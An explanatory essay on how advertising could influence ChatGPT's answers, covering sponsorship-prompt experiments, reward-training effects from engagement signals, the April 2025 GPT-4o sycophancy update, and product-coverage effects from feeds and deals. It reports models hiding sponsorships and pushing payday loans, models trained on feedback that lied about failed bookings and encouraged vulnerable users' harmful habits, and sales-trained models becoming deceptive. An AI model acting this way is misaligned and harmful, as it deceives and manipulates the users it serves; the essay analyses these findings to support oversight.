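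These percentages are the rates at which each model recommends the more expensive flight when given the sponsorship instruction. To get the instruction's effect, we would have to subtract the rate at which the model recommends that flight without it. That rate is presumably low, because a traveller has little reason to pay double for a similar flight. If so, the instruction accounts for most of each figure.

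A second experiment tested whether models would mention a sponsored flight when users asked to book a particular unsponsored one. GPT-5.1, when it reasoned before answering, mentioned it in more than 90% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' features, so checking the answers for accuracy would have missed the problem, as it would have with the drugs.

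When Wu and colleagues instructed models to put the customer first, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that gives its model a list of advertisers therefore cannot rely on an instruction not to favour them, and keeping the list out of the context window is safer.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. The basic finding therefore holds for models outside the original set.

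The exact rates are less certain. Another language model judged whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight, and the rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. That 24-point spread is nearly twice the average effect of the drug ads. In an early version of the replication, one judge used up its output limit on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict, and the measured rate fell to 4.7%. A finding of almost no sponsored recommendations may therefore be the result of faulty measurement.

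One of the matches that Maier and colleagues report is also doubtful. They fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices and got a baseline coefficient of 0.81, which they compare with 0.86 in the original. Their coefficient is on the log-odds scale, where 0.81 means a probability of 69%. The original coefficients look like probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and the one for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning is 0, which would mean 50% on the log-odds scale, although that model seldom recommended the sponsored flight. If so, the original 0.86 means 86%, which is not close to 69%.

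In the same analysis, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by only a few points, and not always upwards. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by almost 80 points. The model's choice depended on whether an airline was a sponsor, but hardly at all on how much the sponsor paid. If a chatbot worked this way, comparing large advertisers with small ones would miss the advantage both had over companies that did not advertise, so a test has to compare companies that pay with companies that don't.

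Maier and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
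| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request for a table also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight. That request on its own works almost as well in the open-weight models, so the table itself may add little. Asking the model to change its role worked least well. (Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), which *Ads for Agents* cites, is about sponsorship bias that comes from an agent's role.)

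These results show that testing a promise of no influence depends heavily on how users word their requests. Someone who tested a chatbot only with requests for the cheapest option could find almost no influence, even if the system steers half of its other users. Strict independence has to hold for every conversation, including those in which the user leaves the choice open.

Unlike the drug ads, the sponsorship instructions also promoted products likely to harm the user. In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans in 71% of trials. In the replication, the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, and a user then described financial distress. Both OpenAI models named a lender or this kind of loan in all 100 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

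Those counts came from a keyword search, which also picks up warnings against a lender. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that is too few replies to establish it. Even if none of the 30 was a miscount, the true overcount could be as high as about 10%. Still, the rates are far too high for miscounts to explain.

The results may differ from those of the drug study because the advertising reached the model differently. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues only showed the model an ad, whereas the loan experiments included a request from the company running the chatbot, and developers train models to follow such requests. But the topics and models also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

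Sponsorship can also make answers worse without favouring a brand. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that models performed roughly 2% worse on certain benchmarks when prompted to serve ads in their responses. A promise limited to brand mentions would not cover this decline, which could affect even users who never ask about products.

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the ad or the sponsorship instruction into the model's context. None of them shows that ChatGPT or any other chatbot on the market is given ads or instructions in this way. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies on commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Two studies are too few to rule it out. Models often fail to disregard advertising that reaches them, so OpenAI's promise about individual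 responses depends on keeping ads and advertiser status away from the model and the software that supplies its context.

### What counts as the answer

ChatGPT now has several features in which the ad and the answer are harder to separate. In each, whether an ad influences "the answer" depends on which text or image we include in Y.

When a user shares an ad through the "Ask ChatGPT" button, ChatGPT's own model writes the reply, so the reply is part of the answer. The user wants the reply to depend on the ad, so comparing it with a reply written without the ad is pointless. We can still ask whether it favours the advertiser.

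OpenAI separately promises that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's responses about ads that users share with it. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the advertiser supplies the ad's text, the text is in the context window, and the drug study suggests that such text can sway a model. A more plausible claim is that ChatGPT responds the same way whether or not the text came from a paid ad. This could be tested by comparing two users who share the same text, one from a paid ad and the other from a shop's web page. If the replies have the same distribution, paying gained the advertiser only the chance that users would ask about the ad.

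The effect may outlast the conversation. If a user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to past chats, it can draw on the exchange about the ad later. Suppose the user asks about a hiking shoe in an ad and, a month later, asks for gift ideas for a friend who hikes. If the model suggests that shoe because of the earlier exchange, the ad has influenced an answer to a question that was not about the ad. The user chose to share the ad with the model, but probably not for this purpose. A promise that makes an exception for "Ask ChatGPT" should specify whether the exception ends with that conversation.

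The introduction that a separate model writes for an ad is better treated as part of the ad. It exists only because the ad does, so if we counted it as part of the answer, every introduction would break the promise. This is fair to users only if they can see where the answer stops, which is easy when the introduction is inside the labelled ad. If it appeared above the label and began "For your trip to Yosemite, you'll also need good shoes", most people would read it as more of ChatGPT's advice, and it should then count as part of the answer. An introduction can also influence later answers if the software includes it in the context for the next turn.

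A reply from a Sponsored Agent has no ad-free version to compare it with, because without the ad the user could not have started the conversation. It makes more sense to treat the agent as a long, interactive ad and exclude its replies from the promise, provided that the label stays visible throughout. If the agent's replies are still in the context window when the user returns to ChatGPT's ordinary answers, a sponsor has written part of the model's input, and the promise should cover how that input affects those answers.

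OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is finished. The answer is the image, and the ad is not part of it. The definition still applies, but Y has to describe a picture. Suppose a user asks for a drawing of a runner. If an ad for brand B makes it more likely that the runner wears recognisable B shoes, the ad has influenced the answer, even though no text mentions B.

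These ads stay on the screen for longer when an image takes longer to arrive, which could also give a company a reason to delay images. Each delayed image could be identical to the one the user would have received without the ad, so the company could do this without breaking a promise about the content of its answers. A company that wants to rule out such delays has to promise that separately.

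## Influence through training on engagement signals

Advertising can affect the model that writes the answers even if that model never receives an ad or a list of advertisers. If ads affect the data the company uses to decide how to train the model and which version to release, they can change the model's weights.

The data most likely to carry this influence are *engagement signals*, records of user behaviour that a company uses to judge or train a model. They include ratings, clicks, return visits and message counts.

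### The model that would have been released

Let w be the weights of the released model. Let w₀ be the weights of the model that the company would have released if no advertising-shaped signal had entered its training or launch decisions. With Y and x as before, the effect is:

Training-time effect = P(Y = 1 | do(W = w, X = x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(W = w₀, X = x))

In both cases, the ad slot is empty and the product database is the same. A signal is shaped by advertising if ads change its value or the importance the company gives it. Ad clicks qualify because they exist only when there are ads. Return visits happen without ads too, but they can qualify because a company may care more about them once each visit can earn ad revenue.

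The model with weights w₀ is still trained on feedback. OpenAI used ratings before it had ads and would presumably have continued, so w₀ reflects whatever use of ratings OpenAI would have made without ads. We also assume that the company has the same money to spend on training in both cases. Otherwise we would be back to comparing OpenAI with an imaginary OpenAI that has no ad business.

Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and one may by chance favour brand B a little more than the other does. To measure the effect properly, a company would have to compare averages over several runs, which is expensive for a large model.

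Switching an ad on and off cannot reveal influence through training. Suppose training on signals shaped by advertising has raised the model's probability of naming B from 50% to 55%. An experimenter who shows B's ad in a random half of conversations will find that the model names B in 55% of answers with or without the ad, because both halves use the same weights. The experimenter will correctly conclude that there is no per-response influence, but would reach the same conclusion if training had raised the probability to 90%.

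Comparing the Free plan with a paid plan fails for the same reason if both use the same model. A Plus subscriber would then get the 55% model without seeing any ads. If the plans use different models, their answers will differ for many reasons unrelated to advertising. OpenAI says on its help page that switching to the ad-free version of the Free plan does not change how ChatGPT answers, which could be true even if advertising had changed the model.

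### How a small reward changes a model

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative importance shape how the model behaves.

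If training did nothing but raise the reward, the model could drift toward odd text that happens to score well. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then looks for the probabilities π that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, π₀(y) is its probability before this training and π(y) is its probability afterwards. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets its weight.

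At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. This means that r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, which we can rearrange to get:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that we scale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the ratio of their probabilities is the old ratio multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

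Suppose two running shoes, A and B, are equally good, and the model recommends each half the time. The company adds a reward of 1 whenever the user clicks an ad. Only B advertises, and users click after 5% of answers that recommend B and 3% of those that recommend A, so recommending B earns 0.02 more reward on average. With β = 0.1, the ratio of B to A recommendations becomes exp(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22, and the model recommends B 55% of the time. If the reward gap were 0.1, the ratio would be exp(1), or about 2.72, and the model would recommend B 73% of the time.

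The table shows the same calculation for brands that start with a smaller share.

| B's share before training | After, with a gap of 0.02 | After, with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

The click reward matters most when the products are about equally good. Suppose A suits beginners better, so the other reward signals favour it by 0.3. Starting from 50/50, training without the click reward would leave B with 4.7% of recommendations. Adding the click gap of 0.02 raises this to 5.7%, an increase of one percentage point, compared with five when the other signals favour neither product. A reviewer who checked whether the model still recommended the better shoe would find that it almost always did.

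The split depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β. If β were 0.05, the gap of 0.02 would produce a 60/40 split. The formula assumes ideal training run to completion. Real training stops earlier and uses one set of weights for every kind of question, so the shift could be smaller than the formula predicts, or it could spread to conversations that never included an ad.

If users click on B more often because B advertises, training on those clicks makes the model favour B, even if the model has no data on who advertises. This preference remains if B stops buying ads, until the chatbot company retrains the model. An experiment that changed B's advertiser status in the company's records would therefore not detect this influence.

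### Three routes from ads to the weights

The most direct route, as in the example, is for the company to use ad clicks or ad revenue as a reward for the answer model. OpenAI has suitable data. It says that by the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying by the click or bidding for outcomes such as purchases. Its ad system also already estimates how likely each user is to engage with an ad. Using the same records to train the answer model would be a separate decision, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has made it.

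A less direct route runs through ratings and retention, which is how often users come back. These signals exist without ads, but ads can change what they are worth. Suppose that answering one more message costs a company 0.2 cents. A subscriber pays the same fee however many messages they send, so the extra message is a loss unless it makes them more likely to renew. If one message in a thousand from free users leads to an ad click worth $4, the average message brings in 0.4 cents, and the company makes 0.2 cents on it. A company that responded by giving more weight to return visits in training would have let advertising influence the model, even though no ad data went into the reward. (OpenAI pledges not to optimise for time spent, which is one signal of this kind.)

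Ads can also affect the ratings themselves, and not always to the advertisers' benefit. Some users annoyed by an ad may give a thumbs-down to the answer above it. Since ads tend to appear under answers about things to buy, training on those ratings would let ads influence the answers by making the model less likely to recommend products.

Finally, a company can leave ads out of the reward but let them affect which model it launches. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In 2025 it said the measures it looked at included ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and "usage patterns". That was before ChatGPT had ads, so the list doesn't show whether OpenAI now includes ad clicks or revenue. But any test on users who see ads could produce those figures, and the company would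 have to decide to ignore them to keep ads from affecting the launch.

The effects of launch decisions can add up. Suppose a company always has two equally helpful candidate models, and by chance one recommends advertisers two percentage points more often than the current model and the other two points less often. If the company launches whichever earns more and builds the next version from it, five launches raise the rate by ten points. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in the model's first year. At the hypothetical company, the engineers who trained the models could truthfully report that they had never used ad data.

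The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators require strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who train the models to behave as intended. Separation would make it harder to use clicks as a reward, but an executive in charge of both teams could still choose between two finished models on the basis of revenue.

### Favouring advertisers and favouring commerce

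These routes can make the model favour particular advertisers, as in the shoe example. They can also change its behaviour more generally, making it more likely to mention products at all or to encourage longer or more frequent conversations.

Rewarding ad clicks can tilt a model's answers both generally and toward particular brands, because a click requires both a conversation in which an ad can appear and a user who is interested in that ad. Rewarding return visits is more likely to cause a general tilt. A user may come back because the model flattered them or ended its answer with an inviting question, and neither favours one brand over another.

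The reward formula applies in the same way to a general change in how the model answers. Suppose the model ends 20% of its answers with an offer to continue, and such answers receive 0.1 more reward because users tend to reply. With β = 0.1, the share rises to about 40%. Each offer might be polite and even useful, and no brand would gain an advantage over its rivals.

To measure the general tilt, we therefore need a different Y, such as the length of the answer or whether it suggests buying something. Someone who asks how to mend a pair of shoes and gets a list of new pairs to buy has been poorly served, even if the list treats every brand fairly.

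### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback helped to make GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

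The decision to launch the model mattered as much as the reward used to train it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. Within days of the release, it changed the model's hidden instructions and then restored the previous version of the model. It later called the release the wrong decision.

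ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so ads cannot have caused this. The episode is evidence that a feedback signal that a company adds for good reasons can change a released model in a way nobody intended, and that an A/B test can fail to catch the change. It also shows that a company without advertisers can still want users to come back, and train a worse model as a result.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes are useful, but a test for sycophancy would not detect a preference for one shoe brand. Users noticed the April update because the change in tone was obvious in single replies. Someone who asked about shoes twice a year would not notice that B's share of recommendations had risen from 50% to 55%.

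### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same mechanism experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the ones that had received especially good or bad feedback.

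In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave worse feedback when the model admitted it. During training, the model increasingly claimed that the booking had succeeded. It also sometimes tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The reward contained nothing about lying, but lying led to better ratings than telling the truth.

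In another setting, users described harmful habits to a therapist chatbot. The researchers made only some users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged their habits, while it gave the others appropriate advice.

An average would almost hide an influence that affects only a few users, since a change of 50 percentage points for 2% of users is an average effect of one point across all users. A test that used only messages from typical users would not detect it.

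Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably expose the manipulation, because the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than before training. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models' reasoning in a hidden scratchpad mostly justified the behaviour that training had rewarded.

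The experiment used a small model that is now old, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting. They argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, given their result with 2% of users. Their argument is reasonable for the therapy setting, the only one where they varied the share of vulnerable users, but less certain elsewhere.

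In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later study closer to commerce, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. This shows that rewarding sales can make a model more deceptive, but not how much it would change an ordinary chatbot's answers, because these models were writing sales pitches rather than neutral advice.

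### What OpenAI discloses about training data

OpenAI does not say in its privacy policies or help pages whether it uses ad interactions to train the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, and it does not explicitly claim the right to do so.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in May, describes using ad data to personalise ads and measure how well they work. It also lists "usage data", which includes the actions users take and the types of content they engage with, and it allows OpenAI to use personal data to improve its services. A broad reading would permit training on ad clicks, since a click could count as usage data and a better model is an improved service. But the policy's only example of model training concerns "Content", which means what users type or upload.

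OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) is slightly more specific. It lists usage data among the data that OpenAI processes to improve its services, a purpose that includes training models. In another version of the European policy, OpenAI says it uses data from advertisers, such as purchase records, to "measure and improve the effectiveness of our Services". The corresponding US sentence refers only to the effectiveness of ads. The European wording is broad enough to cover the answer model, although OpenAI's example is showing more relevant ads.

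OpenAI's help pages also leave open whether ad clicks are used in training. *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company trains on conversations unless users opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. The page does not mention ads. *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for model training and ads, but does not explain which of them, if either, would govern the use of ad clicks in training.

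Ads can enter the training data through users' conversations about them. Suppose a user shares an ad for a hiking shoe through the "Ask ChatGPT" button and asks several questions about it. OpenAI may train on that conversation, as on any other, unless the user has opted out or OpenAI filters it out. The same applies when someone sees an ad and types a question about the brand. A brand that advertises heavily could therefore appear more often in the conversations used for training, even if OpenAI never used clicks as a reward. How much this would change the model is unclear, because training on a conversation can improve its answers to such questions without making it more likely to recommend the brand.

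OpenAI's most relevant statement came from Asad Awan on the day the ad test began. He said in the OpenAI Podcast episode *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers must be independent of ads both visually and "in how the models are trained". This would most naturally rule out rewarding models for ad clicks. He did not mention launch decisions or say whether the principle covers ratings and return visits that ads have made more valuable.

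### The argument from incentives

Evidence about OpenAI's training is thin, so critics have mostly argued from the company's incentives. Sergey Brin and Larry Page made a similar argument about search engines in 1998, when they were doctoral students building Google. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

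Zoë Hitzig made a related argument about ChatGPT in a February 2026 *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. Hitzig is an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she resigned on the day the ad test began. She does not think ads are bad in themselves, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

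Applied to training, the argument depends on four premises: some answers earn more than others, the company can train its model to give those answers more often, users will not notice, and the company's rules against doing this will weaken as the money grows.

Some answers plausibly earn a chatbot company more than others. Brin and Page observed that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. For the query "cellular phone", their prototype's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine paid by phone advertisers would have trouble defending that result. A chatbot that tells someone their old shoes are fine loses a chance to sell an ad click. But a user who gets honest advice may return for years, so the most profitable answer over a long period may also be the most helpful. The premise is stronger for a company with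 a year-end revenue target, as OpenAI has.

The GPT-4o update supports the premise that a company can shift its model in a profitable direction, and shows that it could do so unintentionally. Users quickly recognised the flattery, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a small preference between similar products. Brin and Page made a similar point about search engines, writing that even experts find them hard to evaluate and that the market would probably tolerate subtle bias better than the open sale of top positions.

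The premise that the rules will weaken has the least support. According to Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*, Hitzig argued that companies often begin with strict rules to protect users but gradually change them under pressure to increase revenue, as she believes happened at Facebook. This is an argument from analogy, and one company's history cannot show how likely another is to follow the same path.

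Hitzig also warned that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that using this archive for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. The results with simulated users make this concern more concrete, because a model that can pick out the most suggestible 2% of users from a few personal details could do a great deal of harm if training rewarded it for sales.

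OpenAI replies that it ranks revenue last among its priorities. On the podcast, Awan listed them in order as user trust, user value, advertiser value and revenue. He gave the example of a relevant ad that leads to a purchase but leaves the user wondering whether the app was listening through the microphone. OpenAI would reject that ad because it damages trust, even though it is valuable to the user. When the host asked whether a future ad division might want to remove the separation between the ads and the model, Awan answered that every OpenAI product depends on trust and that the company cannot drift while its incentives are set up that way.

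Ranking trust above revenue is a good rule for the case Awan described, because the user there became suspicious. It protects less against a change that users don't notice. In August, OpenAI reported that its measures of trust had remained strong as ads expanded. Those measures could remain equally strong if the model had come to recommend B 55% of the time, since users would have no reason to trust it less. The ranking would prevent such a change only if OpenAI checks whether the model deserves trust as well as whether users report it.

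OpenAI still has a strong reason not to favour advertisers deliberately. Many employees would know, some might leave and talk about it, and the damage would extend far beyond the ad business. This deterrent works less well against a bias towards advertisers that emerges from ratings or launch tests, because there may be no decision for anyone to expose.

OpenAI also answers that it does not depend on ads. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the long-term focus is on products that people and businesses value enough to pay for. The company describes ads as one part of its business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise sales and developer fees. This other revenue does weaken the pressure, though less so if ads come near the goal of $100 billion a year by 2030 that Axios reported. Subscriptions also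 don't protect against a general tilt toward frequent use, because a subscription business needs people to come back too.

Paying customers may restrain OpenAI more by using the same model as free users than by providing revenue. If free users and businesses get the same weights, a model that favours shoe advertisers is also a worse product for a company that pays for impartial research, and OpenAI would risk losing that customer. But a company that trained a separate model for its free plan could let ad revenue shape that model without making the models it sells any worse.

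## Influence on which products and sources are covered

Training changes how a model chooses among the products available to it. A provider's business deals can also change which products are available. If one shop sends its catalogue to ChatGPT and a rival does not, information about the rival's shoes may never reach the model, in which case even a fair choice among the remaining shoes will leave them out.

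For coverage influence, the outcome is the candidate set, including what is missing from it, and the treatment is any commercial relationship with the provider, not only ads. Let j be a product or source, C the candidate set and R the full list of the provider's commercial relationships. The effect is:

Coverage effect on j = P(j ∈ C | do(R = r, X = x)) − P(j ∈ C | do(R = r₀, X = x))

Here r is the actual list and r₀ is the comparison list. The model's weights, the user's messages, the products and their web pages are the same in both cases. The contents of the product database can differ, although we held them fixed when defining per-response influence.

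R has to be the whole list of deals because the set has a limited number of places. A small shoemaker with no deals can lose its place to a rival that has a deal, and removing the shoemaker's own deals would not show this because there are none to remove. The definition includes that loss if r₀ is an empty list. To measure what one company gained from its deals, r₀ can instead be the actual list without them.

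According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT also considers what the model generated before it saw any new search results, so products outside the candidate set can still appear. This mostly helps famous brands, so being in the candidate set matters most for products that few people have written about.

### How a fair choice can favour partners

Suppose there are ten equally good running shoes, and four come from companies that have deals with the provider. The search software retrieves all four partner shoes and three of the other six. The model then picks one of the seven at random, so it picks a partner shoe 57% of the time (four in seven). If the software had retrieved all ten shoes, the model would have picked a partner shoe 40% of the time.

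| | All ten retrieved | Seven retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's shoe wins | 40% | 57% |
| Chance for each partner shoe | 10% | 14.3% |
| Average chance for each other shoe | 10% | 7.1% |
| If the model names three shoes, all are partners' | 3.3% | 11.4% |

Before the search begins, a partner's shoe is twice as likely to be picked as another shoe, even though the model treats every shoe it receives identically. Someone who examined only the model's choice would find that each shoe in the set had one chance in seven, whoever made it, and would correctly report that the model does not favour partners.

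The software can produce this tilt without retrieving every partner product, as long as it retrieves them at twice the rate of others. In a catalogue of 10,000 shoes, 4,000 from partners, it might retrieve 2% of the partner shoes and 1% of the rest. That makes 80 partner shoes and 60 others, so partners again win 57% of the time.

When products differ in quality, leaving some out can also hurt the user. Suppose that one of the six non-partner shoes is clearly the best of the ten, and that the model always picks the best shoe it receives. If the software drops three of the six at random, the best shoe is missing half the time. The user then gets a worse shoe, even though the model picked the best one it received.

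### Product feeds

OpenAI states on its shopping page that "Product results are not ads." It says ChatGPT selects products using the model's earlier responses, data such as prices and descriptions from merchants and other providers, other third-party content, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. It also warns that ChatGPT may not show every available product.

Merchants can apply to send OpenAI a product feed, a regularly updated file listing what they sell. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says that merchants share feeds so that their catalogues are "fully represented in ChatGPT". Catalogues without a feed are presumably represented less fully. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and several other large retailers had connected their catalogues by March.

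A shop's products can also be covered because of another company's deal. ChatGPT already has the product data of merchants that use Shopify, which provides software for online shops, and those merchants don't have to do anything. Two equally good shoe shops could therefore differ in coverage because they chose different shop software, even though neither has dealt with OpenAI directly. This is another reason to define R as the provider's whole list of relationships.

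OpenAI's *Feed Reference*, its technical instructions for product feeds, gives the best evidence that the company separates unpaid results from ads. Each product has separate settings for search, ads and checkout. Search is on unless the merchant turns it off. The ads setting is normally off and is "Independent of search eligibility". A merchant can therefore enter the unpaid results without buying ads and can stay in them after it stops advertising.

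These settings determine whether a product is eligible, but OpenAI says eligibility does not guarantee display. Thousands of shoes may be eligible for a few places, and the settings don't show how the software chooses among them. Feeds also seem to affect this choice, since Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI's documentation described them as indexed for "retrieval and ranking".

### Checkout

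In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed sale. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) noted that the fee would add to the company's revenue while it was spending many billions a year on its models.

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) states that Instant Checkout "doesn't influence ChatGPT's product results" and that items offering it "are not preferred". This seems to conflict with its statement that, when several merchants sell the same product, the factors that determine their order include "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

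Both statements can be true because they are about different outcomes. Suppose two shops sell the same shoe at the same price, and only one has enabled Instant Checkout. ChatGPT recommends the shoe either way, so the checkout deal has no effect on which product it recommends. But the deal does affect which shop is listed first, and OpenAI earns a fee if the user buys there through ChatGPT. The order can also affect the price the user sees. According to OpenAI's current shopping page, ChatGPT's first response typically shows the first listed merchant's price, which may not be the lowest.

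OpenAI said it used this factor to improve the user's experience, and buying in one step is convenient, so one could argue that the convenience influenced the order, not the fee. To test this, OpenAI would have to waive the fee for some merchants and see whether they kept their places. If they did, the fee would have no effect of its own. The commercial relationship as a whole would still affect the order, because only merchants that had agreed to pay could offer the convenience.

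OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in March 2026 and let merchants use their own checkouts. Its shopping page no longer lists checkout as a factor. The page now lists "factors like" availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller, so unlisted factors may still count.

The question is likely to come up again with dots, assistants that can make purchases. Digiday reports that a dot can check out on "supported sites" through ChatGPT Wallet once the user approves the purchase. It makes sense for an assistant that has to complete a purchase to favor shops where it can do so. If it considered only those shops, the supported sites would become its candidate set.

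### Apps and the dispute over Target

Companies can also build apps that run inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app, for example, takes users from a conversation to a shopping page with their Walmart account and payment details. In December 2025, two months before ChatGPT had ads, suggestions for such apps started an argument about what counts as an ad.

Nigam reports in *OpenAI denies showing Ads on ChatGPT after user complaints* that ChatGPT displayed a prompt for the retailer Target while a user on the paid Plus plan was researching BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. His screenshot drew more than half a million views. Daniel McAuley, a data scientist at OpenAI, replied that the prompt was an app suggestion, not an ad. OpenAI had been adding partners' apps and was testing ways to help users discover them. A suggestion for the fitness company Peloton drew the same complaint and denial.

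Many users replied that an unrequested brand suggestion in an unrelated conversation works as an ad, whatever OpenAI calls it. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, conceded that it "fell short" and said it had turned the suggestions off while it made them more accurate and gave users more control. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said no ad tests were running.

McAuley was right if an ad is a paid, labelled placement and Target had not paid for the suggestion. Defining ads by payment is clear in principle, but users cannot see contracts, and an app can benefit OpenAI without any payment for a particular prompt. The complaining users defined ads by their function, which is closer to what bothered them. But that definition is too broad, because it also covers ChatGPT suggesting Target to someone looking for cheap towels.

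The definition of coverage influence avoids this argument. If Target had not built an app for ChatGPT, the prompt for that app could not have appeared, and no other shop without an app could appear there, however relevant it was. A commercial relationship therefore determined which companies the software could suggest, whether or not anyone paid. OpenAI could keep a promise limited to ads and still put app suggestions in every conversation.

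### Content licences and crawler access

For news, the candidates are articles. A chatbot company can get them by crawling the web, using software that visits and copies pages, or by paying publishers for a licence. Publishers can ask companies not to crawl their sites. Several studies have examined whether ChatGPT cites licensed publishers more often. Most found that it does, but they provide less evidence about why.

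*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by researchers in Hamburg, compares ChatGPT's web version with the API, which other programs use to access OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, which has a licence deal with OpenAI, made up about 13% of references in the web version and 2% in the API. One of them, welt.de, was the top source in the web version and ranked 61st in the API.

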